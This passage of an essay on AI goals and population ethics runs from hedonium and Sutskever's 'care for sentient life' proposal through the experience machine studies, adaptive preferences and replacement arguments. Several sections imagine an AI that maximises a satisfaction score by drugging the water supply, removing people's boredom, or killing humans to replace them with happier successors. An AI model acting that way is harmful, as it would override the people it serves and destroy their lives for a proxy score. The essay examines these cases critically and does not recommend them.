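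Humans would be unlikely to survive this, even if the AI were not hostile to them. In a passage quoted by Häggström (2014), Bostrom reasons that simulating existing human brains is not the most efficient way to produce pleasure, so "a likely consequence is that we all die". He is reluctant to accept this sacrifice, partly because the AI could achieve almost as much good while harming us far less. The million-unit example shows the same thing on a small scale.

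Hedonium in the strict sense is possible only if something so simple can feel pleasure. If pleasure needs a memory, a body or a sense of self, the being that can feel it using the fewest resources will look more like an animal or a person. But the AI builds whatever fits its definition of pleasure, and if that definition is wrong, it could fill the galaxy with circuits that feel nothing.

### Are flourishing people ever the most efficient solution?

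Yudkowsky and Soares make a much broader claim in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, arguing that happy, healthy and free people are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem. They are answering a kind of hopeful argument they often hear. For example, Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of AI research, believed that an AI that liked to simplify things would love humans because humans are so good at simplifying. The AI company xAI planned to make its AI care as much as possible about truth and curiosity, and expected people to be safe because they produce truths and are interesting.

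Yudkowsky and Soares replace these attractive goals with a neutral one, symmetry. An AI that loved symmetry might not keep humans, even though they have two matching sides and manufacture many wheels. It could rearrange the atoms in a human body into something more symmetrical, and build factories that make symmetrical objects more efficiently than human civilisation does. Even if only humans would do, it would still favour cloned humans stored using few resources over the people now alive. The goal would therefore protect none of the things people hoped it would: their place as the AI's source of symmetry, their individual lives, or their freedom.

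Farm animals are a real example. Hens were the cheapest source of eggs, so farmers who cared mainly about the number of eggs kept them, but in very bad conditions. Breeders also replaced the chickens of a thousand years ago with birds that lay faster and grow more meat. Some modern chickens have breasts so large that they cannot walk. Cattle farmers who treat their animals less impersonally still decide which of them may mate. Cows may also be replaced, because several companies are trying to make beef without them.

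The comparison is weakest on suffering. A farmer sells eggs, and a miserable hen can lay plenty of them, but a miserable captive would add little to an AI's measure of human satisfaction. A closer comparison would be an imaginary farm whose customers paid for the hens' contentment. That farm might give its hens more space, but it might also breed hens that were content in a cage. So the example of breeding carries over to an AI with this measure much better than the example of the cages.

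Farms also compete, and one that spends too much on each egg may go out of business. An AI without rivals doesn't face that pressure. It would crowd people together only if its objective gave it a reason to, as maximising total satisfaction would. If it maximised average satisfaction, it could give everyone a large house without lowering its score.

The argument also depends on what technology allows. Farmers still keep cows because they cannot yet make beef more cheaply without them, and an AI that could not yet redesign people might do best by improving ordinary lives. Yudkowsky and Soares describe what a very capable AI would eventually prefer. Their argument does not cover how long people would be useful before then, or whether they could correct the AI's goal in that time.

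Yudkowsky and Soares make an exception for an AI that cares about people's welfare for its own sake. They point out that pressure to treat chickens better comes from people who care about chickens, not from an interest in eggs alone. An AI that maximises human satisfaction does not qualify for the exception, even though its goal, unlike symmetry, is about humans, because it values a score that any human could provide. Helping the people now alive to flourish is the most efficient way to achieve a goal only if the goal refers both to those people and to their flourishing.

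### Sutskever's AI that cares for sentient life

In November 2025, Ilya Sutskever, the founder of Safe Superintelligence and former chief scientist at OpenAI, proposed a goal wider than human welfare. He told Dwarkesh Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that AI companies should aim to build an AI that is "robustly aligned to care about sentient life specifically". Sentient beings are those that can have experiences such as pleasure and pain.

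He did not describe a training method or define "care". Later in the interview he was less specific, saying that the first real superintelligence should care for sentient life, care for people, be democratic, or combine some of these. SSI has revealed little since. In August 2026, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* still called the company's operations a mystery. In October, Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* reported that SSI's website described its single goal and product as "a safe superintelligence".

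Sutskever makes the proposal mainly because he thinks care for all sentient life may be easier to build into an AI than care for humans alone, since the AI will itself be sentient. He compares this with human empathy for animals and mentions mirror neurons, brain cells that respond both when an animal acts and when it sees another perform the same action. He believes people model others with the same brain circuits they use to model themselves because this is the most efficient way, and that empathy is a by-product. An AI might come to care about other sentient beings in the same way.

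The comparison with animals is not very reassuring, since humans feel this empathy and still run chicken farms. Sutskever acknowledged that one might think human empathy for animals too weak, but said that it does exist. Empathy based on resemblance might also favour other AIs, which would probably be more like the AI than humans are. Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt his premise. They write in their online supplement that a superintelligence will not necessarily be conscious, and that even a conscious one would be unlikely to want a universe full of flourishing minds.

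There is also a moral case for the wider goal. *The real AI nightmare* (2024), an opinion piece in the Los Angeles Times, had already argued for "sentient alignment", in which AI acts in the interests of humans, other animals and any sentient AI. It warns that an AI that serves only people's immediate interests may harm animals, and reports that large meat and fish producers are experimenting with AI systems, including some that control animals with sounds or electric shocks. A narrower alternative would have the AI consider animals only as far as people care about them. Rodriguez Moret cites Stuart Russell's view that human preferences already include animals' well-being. An AI built that way would have no reason to mass-produce contented creatures unless people wanted them.

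Whether Sutskever's AI would protect the people now alive depends on how it cares about them. If it cares about each existing being and wants that being's life to go well, it has no reason to replace anyone with someone easier to satisfy. But it might instead try to maximise the welfare of sentient life as a whole. That objective extends the goal of maximising human welfare to all sentient beings, and it leads towards hedonium.

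Patel doubted that this was the best goal for anyone who wants humans to keep some control, because he expects most sentient beings to be AIs eventually, with trillions and later quadrillions of them. Eight billion people among one quadrillion AIs would make up 0.0008% of the population. Such a small minority need not be in danger if every being's life is secure, but it is in danger if the AI adds up everyone's welfare and resources are scarce, because each human then has to add more to the total than the AIs that the same resources could support.

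Sutskever agreed that his criterion might not be the best one, but he still wanted companies to consider it on a short list of ideas. He also thought it would help if someone could cap the power of the strongest AI, though he was not sure how. He said that if a sufficiently powerful system cared for sentient life very single-mindedly, "we might not like the results". As one remedy, he suggested not building an AI that pursues a single reward without limit. People chase one reward, tire of it and move on to another, and an AI that did the same might never replace everyone.

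An earlier comparison of Sutskever's would give existing people more protection. In Time's *Ilya Sutskever*, published while he was still at OpenAI, he pointed to human babies as proof that a less intelligent being can have more intelligent ones act in its interests. Parents care about their own child, and few would exchange a difficult baby for one that cried less. An AI that cared about people in this way would not want to replace them, however easily the replacements could be satisfied. Sutskever asked how this "imprinting" works, and two years later he still had no answer that satisfied him. He told Patel that it is mysterious how evolution gives people such complicated desires.

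## Is a life made easy to satisfy a worse life?

Suppose the AI never kills or replaces anyone. It puts its drug in the water, the average rating climbs from 0.80 to 0.97, and the people who gave the old ratings are still there to give the new ones. If someone asks whether the drug has harmed them, they sincerely say no. A critic who still sees a loss can argue as follows:

1. The altered people are more satisfied with their lives than they were before.
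2. Satisfaction is not all that makes a life good for the person living it.
3. The alteration takes away some of the other things that do.
4. So the altered people may be worse off, even though they deny it.

The conclusion is only that they *may* be worse off, because the extra satisfaction could outweigh the loss. As a rough illustration, let a person's well-being be

W = aS + bG

where S is satisfaction, G is everything else that makes a life good, and a and b are their weights. The drug raises S by 0.17. If the weights are equal, people end up worse off only if G falls by more than 0.17. If satisfaction has three times the weight, G has to fall by more than 0.51. A critic therefore has to show that the other goods matter a great deal, or that the drug destroys a great deal of them.

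### Contentment and happiness

The nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill was a kind of hedonist, since he defined happiness as pleasure and the absence of pain. But in *Utilitarianism* he denied that the most easily satisfied beings are the happiest. He wrote that a being with little capacity for enjoyment has the best chance of fully satisfying it, while a more gifted being will always find its happiness imperfect. In his view, anyone who concludes that the simpler being is better off has confused happiness with contentment.

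Suppose a gifted person who could enjoy 100 units of pleasure gets 60, and a simple person who could enjoy 5 gets all 5. If people rate their lives by how close they come to the best they can imagine, the gifted person answers 0.6 and the simple person answers 1.0, with a twelfth of the pleasure. The AI can raise such ratings by reducing how much pleasure people can feel. Even a hedonist should object to that, because ratings can rise while pleasure falls.

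Mill also thought that some pleasures are better in quality, whatever their amount. He would compare two pleasures by asking people who have experienced both. If almost all of them prefer one, even though it brings more discontent, and would not give it up for any quantity of the other, that one is better. He was confident that such people choose the life that uses their higher faculties, and he concluded that it is "better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied." In Mill's view, the fool disagrees only because he knows one side of the question. Gibbs (1986) complains that philosophers usually discuss this much-quoted argument without noticing its ambiguities or its merit.

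One difficulty is that plenty of educated people drift into idleness and seem to like it. Mill replied that such people had lost the capacity for the higher pleasures before they turned to the lower ones, so they were not choosing between the two. He compared this capacity to a tender plant that dies easily if nobody feeds it. By the same reasoning, people on the drug are no longer competent to judge it. But the reply is too convenient if the only evidence that someone has lost the capacity is that they prefer the simpler life. Mill needs independent evidence, such as an inability to follow a novel they used to love.

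Socrates is not an ideal judge either. He has tried the fool's pleasures only with his own mind, and he may find them dull for reasons that wouldn't bother a fool. A drug that wears off would allow a fairer comparison, because people could take it for a year, stop, and then decide. Mill expected people to reject a lower form of life except to escape extreme unhappiness. But he also treated the majority verdict of experienced judges as final, so if most people who had tried the drug wanted to resume taking it, his own rule would favour the drug.

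### Being worse off without minding

Thomas Nagel (1970), in *Death*, argues that someone can suffer a misfortune they will never notice. His example is close to the case of easily satisfied humans. An intelligent man has a brain injury that leaves him with the mind of a contented infant. A custodian can satisfy the few desires he has left, so he has no cares. Nagel says most people would regard this as a severe misfortune, mainly for the man himself, although he does not mind it.

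The victim is hard to identify, because a contented baby is not unfortunate and the intelligent adult no longer seems to be there. Nagel answers that good and bad fortune mostly happen to a person with a history and a set of possibilities, rather than to a momentary state of mind. Anyone who considers who the man was, and who he could be now, can see what he has lost. Nagel thinks the same about a man whose friends betray him behind his back. If the man found out, he would suffer because betrayal is bad, and it was already bad before he knew.

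This is a good reply to the claim that unnoticed losses are impossible, but it doesn't show that the drug causes a large one. Nagel's patient has lost language, work and almost every adult relationship, whereas people on the drug may keep all three and lose only some ambition and envy. An antidepressant may even give back friendships and interests that an illness had taken away. The worry about the AI is that its score gives it no reason to stop at a mild dose, or to preserve anything that uses resources without adding to satisfaction.

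The account also becomes harder to apply as time passes. Nagel says that blindness is no misfortune for a mole, and would not be one for humans if we were naturally blind. He then doubts that what is normal determines what counts as a misfortune, since a painful death would be just as unpleasant if everyone were bound to have one. Children who grow up drinking the drugged water have never known life without it, but they would become more restless if the AI turned off the supply, so in that sense life without the drug is still possible for them.

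### The experience machine

The philosopher Robert Nozick made the best-known argument that there is more to a good life than how it feels. He published it in 1974 and revised it in 1989, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* quotes the revised version at length. Friendly beings from another galaxy offer you a machine that can give you any experiences you like for the rest of your life, such as writing a great poem or loving someone who loves you back. Once inside, you won't remember having plugged in. Everyone else has the same offer, so nobody needs you to stay outside. If only experience matters, you should accept. Nozick expected people to refuse because they want to do things, not just feel as if they had, and to be a certain kind of person.

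Most philosophers agree with him. In a 2020 survey of 1,642 of them, reported in PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, about 77% said they would not enter the machine and 13% said they would. This reaction does not refute hedonism by itself, though for years many writers thought it did. Most people also want to be rich, and that does not make wealth good in itself. The argument has to be that the best explanation for people's refusal is that contact with reality is good for them.

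In 2010, Felipe De Brigard tested a rival explanation, *status quo bias*, which is an irrational preference for whatever situation one is already in. He told students that they had been living in a machine all along and asked whether they wanted to leave. Some heard nothing about their real lives, some heard that they were prisoners in a maximum-security jail, and some heard that they were millionaire artists in Monaco. Dan Weijers then asked people to advise a stranger, Boris, who had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and had enjoyed himself far more there. In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (2017), Richard Rowland changed the story so that both lives would be equally enjoyable. Weijers's *Experience Machine Experiments* (2018) reported two more versions, including one in which the person's family and friends had all plugged into machines of their own.

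| Scenario | Researcher | People asked | Chose the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nozick's original | Weijers, 2014 | 79 | 16% |
| Already inside, real life not described | De Brigard | 24 | 46% |
| Already inside, real life in prison | De Brigard | 24 | 87% |
| Already inside, real life rich in Monaco | De Brigard | 24 | 50% |
| Boris, machine more enjoyable | Weijers, 2014 | 82 | 54.5% |
| Boris, both equally enjoyable | Rowland | 81 | 10% |
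| Updated machine | Weijers | 140 | 42% |
| Updated machine, family and friends plugged in | Weijers | 101 | 68% |

Status quo bias clearly affects the answers, but it doesn't explain all of them, because about half of the students who were told nothing about their real lives, or were told that they were rich in Monaco, wanted to leave the machine. Rowland points out that De Brigard's scenarios are themselves biased towards the machine, since they make it the status quo. If the bias were equally strong in both directions, the unbiased figure would lie midway between 16% and 46%, at about 31% in favour of the machine. That is only a rough estimate from small groups who read different stories. Weijers's breakdown of his own results also suggests that status quo bias is only part of the explanation. Moving from Nozick's wording to the Boris story raised support for the machine by roughly 40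 percentage points, of which he attributes 12 to neutralising the status quo, 12 to choosing for a stranger and 16 to removing irrelevant details.

Doubts about the story and attachment to family also distort the answers. In Weijers's 2014 study, about a third of those who refused had not accepted the story's terms, for instance because they worried that the machine would break down. The jump from 42% to 68% suggests that many people care more about staying with their families than about reality as such, and an AI that altered everybody at once would not separate families.

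Rowland's result is the most awkward one for hedonists, who should be indifferent between two equally enjoyable lives. His respondents had no option to say that the choice made no difference, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers a serious flaw. But Rowland also asked them to explain their answers, and only one of the 73 who chose reality said they would have picked such an option. He thinks many people hold a mixed view, on which contact with reality is good for us but enough pleasure is better. That would explain why many more students left the machine for Monaco than for prison.

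De Brigard is not persuaded. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), he adds risk aversion to the list of possible biases and points to people who find meaning in virtual worlds such as *Second Life*. In *Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being* (2018), Chad Stevenson thinks both sides have misread the evidence, because the scenarios do not elicit intuitions about what is good for a person.

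The machine also differs from the drug in that people in the machine have false beliefs about nearly everything, while people on the drug see the world as it is and simply need less from it. The *experience pill* that Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven tested is more like the drug, because it improves how life feels without changing what a person perceives. They found that 53% of people favoured the pill, compared with 29% for the machine. Someone who objects to the pill cannot appeal to lost contact with reality, and has to argue instead that feelings ought to suit the situation, for example that a person should grieve when a friend dies. The experiments therefore support the claim that people value more than pleasure, but give much less support to the claim that a contented person on the drug is worse off.

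### Adaptive preferences

People also come to want less without any drug. In Aesop's fable, a fox who cannot reach some grapes decides they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster used the fable to describe *adaptive preferences*, which form when people unconsciously stop wanting what they cannot have, to escape the pain of wanting it. His essay *Sour grapes* asks why utilitarians should judge a society by how well it satisfies people's wants if the available options have already shaped those wants. The fox does not object when someone else eats the grapes, but only because he expected never to get them.

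Ingrid Robeyns, in *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, quotes the economist Amartya Sen's remark that a hungry, homeless and sick person can still rank high on happiness after learning to "take pleasure in small mercies". Sen concluded that neither happiness nor fulfilled desire is a reliable measure of well-being. Martha Nussbaum applies the idea to people who do not want things on her list of central human capabilities because injustice, ignorance or unthinking habit has deformed their preferences. A government that relied on a satisfaction survey could overlook these people, and an AI that relied on one would have a reason to create more people like them.

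It is uncertain how common such adaptation is. Robeyns describes Tania Burchardt's study of British people born in 1970, which found that among sixteen-year-olds who were able to stay in full-time education, past deprivation strongly influenced whether they did. David Clark, reviewing evidence from poorer countries, found only limited support for the adaptation argument. Serene Khader warns that outsiders can easily blame a woman's psychology for what is really a lack of options, misread a sensible trade-off, or fail to recognise a good life in an unfamiliar culture. Critics of altered people could make the same mistakes.

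Elster locates the fault in the way the preference arose, behind the person's back. Khader locates it partly in the result. On her definition, an adaptive preference conflicts with a person's basic flourishing, arises in conditions that are bad for flourishing, and would probably not have arisen in better ones. The two accounts come apart in cases like these:

- An AI secretly drugs a gambler, who loses the urge to gamble and recovers his savings and his marriage. The process was wrong, but his life is probably better.
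- A well-informed adult asks for a treatment that leaves her with the mind of Nagel's contented infant. Nobody deceived or forced her, yet her life seems worse.

Most people would probably deny that the AI could make drugging the water acceptable by holding a referendum first, which would follow if only the process mattered. They would probably also deny that it could drug people without asking whenever the outcome was good enough, as it could if only the result mattered. How a preference arose seems to matter mainly for whether the AI has wronged someone, while the result seems to matter mainly for how good that person's life then is. A defender of desire theories can connect the two by counting only those satisfied desires that a person formed freely. The contentment of drugged people would then add little to their well-being.

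Wanting less can also be wise. Donald Bruckner, in *In defense of adaptive preferences*, argues that many adaptive preferences are fully rational and worth pursuing. Hugh Breakey, in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, compares modern criticisms of such preferences with the ancient Greek case for scaling back one's desires. A short man who gives up on professional basketball and takes up chess has lost little, can explain his reasons, and can return to basketball if he grows. The fox also has better prospects than someone on the drug, because he may want the grapes again once he can reach them. The AI could perhaps have fetched the grapes, but removing the taste for them was easier, and nothing that happens later will bring the taste back.

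### Brave New World

Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* (1932) describes a society that works this way. Technicians grow embryos in bottles and sort them into castes, from clever Alphas to Epsilons, whose brains they stunt by restricting oxygen. Nurses give lower-caste infants electric shocks when they crawl towards books and flowers, so that as adults they will not want either. Recorded voices teach sleeping children to be glad of their caste. Adults have casual sex, constant entertainment and a drug called soma that removes any remaining unhappiness. They have no families, and their rulers have suppressed serious literature and most science because both cause unrest.

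Most of Huxley's characters are satisfied, but their satisfaction has to be maintained. When John, an outsider who grew up reading Shakespeare, throws away a group of workers' ration of the drug soma, they riot until the police spray them with more of it. The other goods are plainly missing from their lives, and the lower castes' tastes fail both tests for adaptive preferences, because the method was cruel and the result is stunted. An Epsilon, a member of the lowest caste, has also lost something in Nagel's sense, since the same embryo could have grown into an ordinary adult, though Nagel leaves open whether an embryo can be the victim of a loss.

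Mustapha Mond, the ruler who defends all this, would make a good judge by Mill's standard, because he was once a gifted physicist and has read the forbidden books. He argues that people are happy because they get what they want and never want what they can't get. Yet his own taste supports Mill. He admits that he sometimes misses science, and he gave it up for power and for other people's happiness, not because he had found soma more rewarding.

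Huxley also makes the critic's case easier by including castes and drudgery, which probably disgust many readers and which an AI with capable machines would not need. The Alphas are a fairer test, since they are intelligent, comfortable and mostly content. But they lack lasting love, serious art and the freedom to pursue an idea wherever it leads. Someone who would still pity a contented Alpha is objecting to the loss of those things rather than to inequality.

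### The hedonist's reply

Hedonists have a better case than Mond's. They argue that critics who say the altered people have lost something important cannot point to a moment when anything is worse for those people. The altered people enjoy their days and do not miss the ambition they once had. If a loss never affects their experience, hedonists see no reason to call it a loss *for the altered people*. On this view, friendship and achievement were valuable for the pleasure they brought, and the drug brings more pleasure with less pain.

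Keeping people as they were also does harm, and the harm falls on people other than the critic. The old average of 0.80 included parents grieving for children and people who were lonely every day. The critic would leave them in that state for the sake of goods that, once changed, they would never miss. It is harder to tell a miserable person to stay miserable because it is more dignified than it is to admire Socrates dissatisfied.

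Hedonists can also explain the critic's reaction. Matthew Silverstein argues that pleasure shapes all our desires, so even the wish to stay out of the machine comes from pursuing pleasure. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer suspect that moral feelings interfere with our judgment of the machine, because people can help others in the real world but not inside it. On this view, people recoil from the drugged population because they see signs that usually accompany unhappiness or selfishness, even though neither is present.

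These explanations have weaknesses. Silverstein has to attribute an unconscious desire for pleasure to people who knowingly choose less of it. If the history of our concern for friendship is a reason to doubt it, the history of our concern for pleasure may be a reason to doubt that too, since evolution produced both. The appeal to misery strongly supports treating miserable people, but it gives no reason to alter someone who is already doing well, unless a rise from 0.80 to 0.97 is worth whatever other goods the person loses.

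The charge of bias is harder to dismiss. Unaltered people made the list of goods that altered people lack, and naturally they listed things they enjoy. Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a test for this kind of bias in 2006. Anyone who thinks it would be bad to make people easier to satisfy should consider whether it would be good to make them harder to satisfy. If both changes seem bad, that person should explain why evolution happened to get the level right. A critic can answer that what matters is whether people still love, learn and make things, not how easily they are satisfied. The critic should then welcome a change that made people easier to satisfy and left all of that intact.

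Altered people are no more neutral than unaltered people. They approve of the drug because they have taken it, much as Bob approved of the conspiracy theories once he believed them. Neither group can settle the question by reporting its own view. But unaltered people can still take the drug later if the hedonist's case persuades them, whereas altered people would not want to go back even if the critic turned out to be right. Given real doubt about who is right, that is a reason to wait, though waiting leaves unhappy people unhappy for longer.

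### A future that lacks only novelty

The critic's argument so far concerns people who have lost several goods at once, but Yudkowsky claims in *Value is Fragile* that losing just one can be enough. He imagines a mind that has almost every human value except boredom, the desire not to do the same thing over and over. It finds one superb experience and repeats it forever. In a second case, a mind has the feeling of making discoveries and helping friends without ever doing either. In a third, a mind makes real discoveries but has no experiences, so nobody enjoys them.

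Yudkowsky thinks human boredom is a peculiarity of our evolution, and that most maximisers would explore only while they expected to gain from it. Suppose an AI has found a kind of day that people rate 0.99, and expects an untried kind to rate 0.90. Trying the new kind would lower that day's expected rating by about 0.09. If 10,000 days remain, and the chance of finding a day that rates a perfect 1.0 is 1 in 10,000, the expected gain over the remaining days is only about 0.01, so the AI repeats the day it knows. Ordinary people would tire of that day and rate it lower, so an AI that maximised satisfaction would have good reason to remove their boredom. They could then live the same day for centuries and rate it 0.99 every time.

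Yudkowsky says that such a loss reduces the value of the future to nothing, a stronger claim than that the future would be dull. The sum W = aS + bG cannot produce that result, because losing one good subtracts only that good's share. If well-being were instead satisfaction multiplied by novelty, a life with no novelty would be worth nothing, however satisfying it was. Yudkowsky does not derive such a rule, and refers readers to his many earlier essays for the argument. Multiplying may be right for some goods. If nobody is conscious, for example, it is plausible that nothing else in the universe is good for anyone. Multiplying is less plausible for novelty. The first performance of the perfect day was worth having, and if a person enjoys the thousandth just as much, that day does not seem worthless.

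In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares call this exact future implausible, because engineers who could give an AI every human value but one could almost surely keep it from acting until they had added the last one. They use the case to show that an AI can share many human desires and still produce a terrible outcome. A hedonist would not find this outcome terrible, since ten thousand perfect days contain ten thousand times the pleasure of one. Someone who thinks a life should progress would count most of those days as repetition, and would still object even though the people living them never notice.

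## Is anything lost when people are replaced by happier successors?

People altered by an AI bear the loss and enjoy the extra satisfaction themselves, but when an AI replaces people, they lose everything and a different group gains. If the successors' lives are good, and they are really happy rather than resigned to bad conditions as people with adaptive preferences are, then anyone who still calls the exchange a catastrophe has to name something that matters besides the amount of well-being in the world.

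### The replacement argument

Traditional utilitarianism holds that an act is right if and only if it leads to at least as much total well-being as any other available act. The total is all positive well-being minus all negative well-being, no matter who has it. Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, tests the theory on a case he calls Suboptimal Earth. Someone can kill every human, or every sentient being on Earth, and replace them with new beings, such as genetically modified animals, brains in vats or sentient machines. The future would then contain more well-being, though perhaps only slightly.

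If acts are judged only by total well-being, killing everyone and replacing them is right when the total would be at least as high as if humanity continued. It is a duty when the total would be higher and no other act would do better, even if replacement would only raise the total from 1,000,000 to 1,000,001. The deaths count against the killing only because the dead lose the well-being they would have had, and the comparison already includes that loss. The argument applies even when nobody suffers, as in a second case, Suboptimal Paradise, where another population would be slightly happier than the existing one.

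The philosopher Dale Jamieson described this objection in 1984, and Knutsson complains that hardly anyone has mentioned it in print since. Philosophers have paid far more attention to a similar objection to *negative* utilitarianism, the theory that we should only minimise suffering. In *Negative Utilitarianism*, R. N. Smart (1958) imagined a ruler with a weapon that could destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. Using it would spare everyone the suffering they would otherwise experience before dying naturally, so the theory would make it the ruler's duty. Smart thought that we would regard this "benevolent world-exploder" as wicked, and that a utilitarian who also counted happiness could explain why, since the weapon would cut happy lives short. That explanation fails in Suboptimal Earth, because the successors more than make up for the lost happiness.

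Knutsson thinks killing is harder to justify in his case than in Smart's. We sometimes accept killing to prevent something worse, as when a vet puts down an injured animal or a police officer shoots someone who is about to commit murder. Killing people to create extra happiness for others has no familiar parallel. Knutsson is not impartial, since he believes that no experience is better than neutral, but his observation doesn't depend on that belief.

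The argument implies that even a perfect measure of well-being, without the flaws of smiles or survey answers, would not be enough to protect humanity. An AI that maximised total well-being would still replace humans whenever their successors' total was larger.

Robert Nozick's *utility monster* is an older objection of the same kind. The monster gets more happiness from any resource than everyone else would lose by giving it up, so utilitarians should apparently sacrifice everything to it, including us. Parfit (1986), in *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, replied that this is a poor test, because the monster's life would have to be millions of times as much worth living as ours to outweigh all of humanity, and we can't imagine such a life even dimly. But he pointed out that a huge population of slightly happy people would also be a utility monster, and we can easily imagine this one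 because each member has only an ordinary small pleasure. The thousand simplified people who outscored ten ordinary ones in the earlier example are a small version of this second monster.

### Killing people who want to live

The most obvious objection to Suboptimal Earth is that it involves killing billions of people who want to go on living. Utilitarians have found it surprisingly hard to give this fact enough weight.

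Singer (2011), in *Taking Life*, approaches the problem through farming. The Victorian essayist Leslie Stephen argued that nobody has a stronger interest in the demand for bacon than the pig, since without that demand there would be no pigs. Singer calls this the *replaceability argument*: killing an animal is acceptable if another animal with an equally pleasant life takes its place. On what he calls the *total view*, which counts the well-being of anyone we might bring into existence, this is hard to resist. Animals then resemble receptacles for pleasure, and breaking one doesn't matter if its contents go into another without spilling. (Singer warns against taking the metaphor too seriously, because pleasure cannot exist without someone to feel it.)

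He then describes two consequences that meat eaters would not like. If it is good to create happy beings, it would seem best to remove almost all humans and fill the planet with a much larger number of small happy animals. And if animals are replaceable, so are humans with similar minds. He imagines parents who have their child cloned at birth to provide spare organs. Engineers modify the clones so that they never develop mentally beyond infancy, and the clones live happily until they are painlessly killed. A modern Leslie Stephen could defend this by saying that nobody has a stronger interest in the demand for organs than the clones, since they would not exist without it.

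A utilitarian could avoid this by adopting the *prior-existence view*, which counts only those who exist already or will exist whatever we do. Singer rejects it because of two cases from Parfit. One pregnant woman refuses a harmless pill that would cure a defect in her fetus. Another woman learns that any child she conceives in the next three months will have the same defect, but she conceives during that time anyway. Both seem to do equal wrong. Yet the second woman's child has a life worth living and could not have had a better one, because waiting would have produced a different child. To explain what she did wrong, we apparently have to count the child she could have had instead.

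McMahan (2025), in *Are animals – and persons – morally "replaceable"?*, argues that these cases don't support replacement. In them, each woman has one child whatever she chooses. Killing someone and creating a substitute adds a person who would otherwise never have existed, and that may be quite a different choice. He compares saving a 20-year-old, who will live to 80, with creating a new person who will live to 60. Each act provides sixty years of life, but few people would think we have equally strong reasons to do them.

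Singer regards self-aware persons as not replaceable because they usually want to go on living and have plans for years ahead, which the birth of somebody else does not fulfil. A being that is conscious but not self-aware doesn't think of itself as existing over time, so it has no wish to go on living that painless killing could frustrate, and Singer regards it as replaceable. On this view, an AI that made people too simple to be self-aware would also remove the main objection to killing them later.

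The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that if other people's desires can outweigh my desire to live, new desires created to take its place should be able to outweigh it too. Singer replied that satisfying a desire you have just created is not a gain in itself, since we don't make ourselves thirsty just because there is plenty of water. He suggested thinking of each new desire as a debt and its satisfaction as cancelling that debt. On this view, successors with billions of satisfied desires would have a balance of zero, which could never make up for frustrating our desires.

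If unsatisfied desires count against a life and satisfied ones add nothing to it, it would have been better if none of us had been born, because nobody satisfies every desire. To avoid that conclusion, Singer adds a second kind of value that does not depend on anyone's desires, such as the value of pleasure, love or knowledge. McMahan answers that this value could again justify replacing people. If it can outweigh a new person's own unsatisfied desires, it should also be able to outweigh an existing person's desire to live. Suppose, with invented numbers, that frustrating one person's desire to live counts as a loss of 1,000, and that each new person adds 1 unit of the second kind of value. Killing someone to create 1,001 new people would then be an improvement. Singer could say that no amount of this value outweighs a frustrated desire, but then it could not outweigh a new person's frustrated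 desires either, and having children would be wrong again.

McMahan thinks that a person's interest in a future benefit depends on how good the benefit would be and how strongly the person is psychologically connected to the future self who would enjoy it. Adults are much more strongly connected to their futures than newborns are, so they have a far stronger interest in staying alive. But large enough numbers could outweigh even this interest, so he concludes that we should accept *constraints* on action, which forbid killing innocent people even when doing so would produce more good.

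Constraints are the best explanation of what is wrong with Suboptimal Earth, since they can forbid replacing people even when the successors' happiness would outweigh the loss. But McMahan doesn't think they are absolute. He allows that replacing a person could be permissible in extreme conditions, though he expects these never to arise in practice. An AI that could create trillions of happy beings by killing eight billion people would come closer to those conditions than anything in ordinary life, so a defender of constraints needs to say whether that many happy beings would make the killing permissible.

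### The claim of things that already exist

The Marxist philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) gave a different reason to resist replacement. In *Rescuing conservatism*, he defends a bias in favour of keeping what is valuable, even when we could replace it with something more valuable. He argues that we can value something as the particular thing it is, not only for the amount of value in it, and that we can also value it because of its special relation to us. He adds, more briefly, that we should accept some things as given and not try to shape everything to our wishes.

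Someone who loves an old friend doesn't want to exchange him for a stranger who is 5% kinder and funnier. People can feel the same way about a language, a city or humanity as a whole. If this attitude is reasonable, S being larger than H doesn't settle the matter, because H contains particular people and things that S doesn't. This reason applies even if nobody kills anyone. If the last ordinary humans died peacefully of old age, their languages, families and unfinished projects could end with them.

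The strength of this reason is much less clear. According to *The Truth in Conservatism* (Harry 2007), Cohen warned his readers at the start not to expect him to say how far we should honour that truth when it conflicts with others. A review of his essay collection *Finding Oneself in the Other* describes the bias as not absolute. Someone could therefore agree with Cohen and still accept replacement if the successors were happy enough.

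Other philosophers explain the appeal of Cohen's examples in ways that make them a weaker argument against replacing humanity. Sass (2021) argues in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* that people who judge acts by their results can account for many of the examples by treating features such as historical significance as valuable in themselves. Humanity's history would then add to H, but a large enough S could still exceed it. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, bases the bias on our psychological attachment to the things in our lives, which makes losing them painful. This explains why an AI should not destroy things while people care about them. It gives humanity as a whole less protection, because once everyone has died, nobody is left to feel the loss, and an AI could also remove people's attachments first.

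A further problem is that every generation replaces the one before it, and nobody calls it a disaster that the people of 1850 are all dead and their descendants run the world. Cohen's defenders can answer that those descendants kept much of what their ancestors valued, including their languages, music and laws, and changed it gradually. An AI that designed its successors from scratch might keep none of it. Cohen's objection is therefore partly a matter of degree, and it would be much weaker if the successors grew up among humans and chose to carry on their traditions.

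### Muzak and potatoes

The third reason concerns the kind of life that would fill the future. Parfit compares population A, ten billion people with excellent lives, with population Z, a vast number of people whose lives are barely worth living. Nothing bad ever happens to the people in Z, but their only pleasures are muzak (bland background music) and potatoes. If each life in A is worth 100 units and each life in Z is worth 0.01, Z has the greater total as soon as it has more than 100 trillion people. Parfit gives the name *Repugnant Conclusion* to the claim that some such Z would be better than A.

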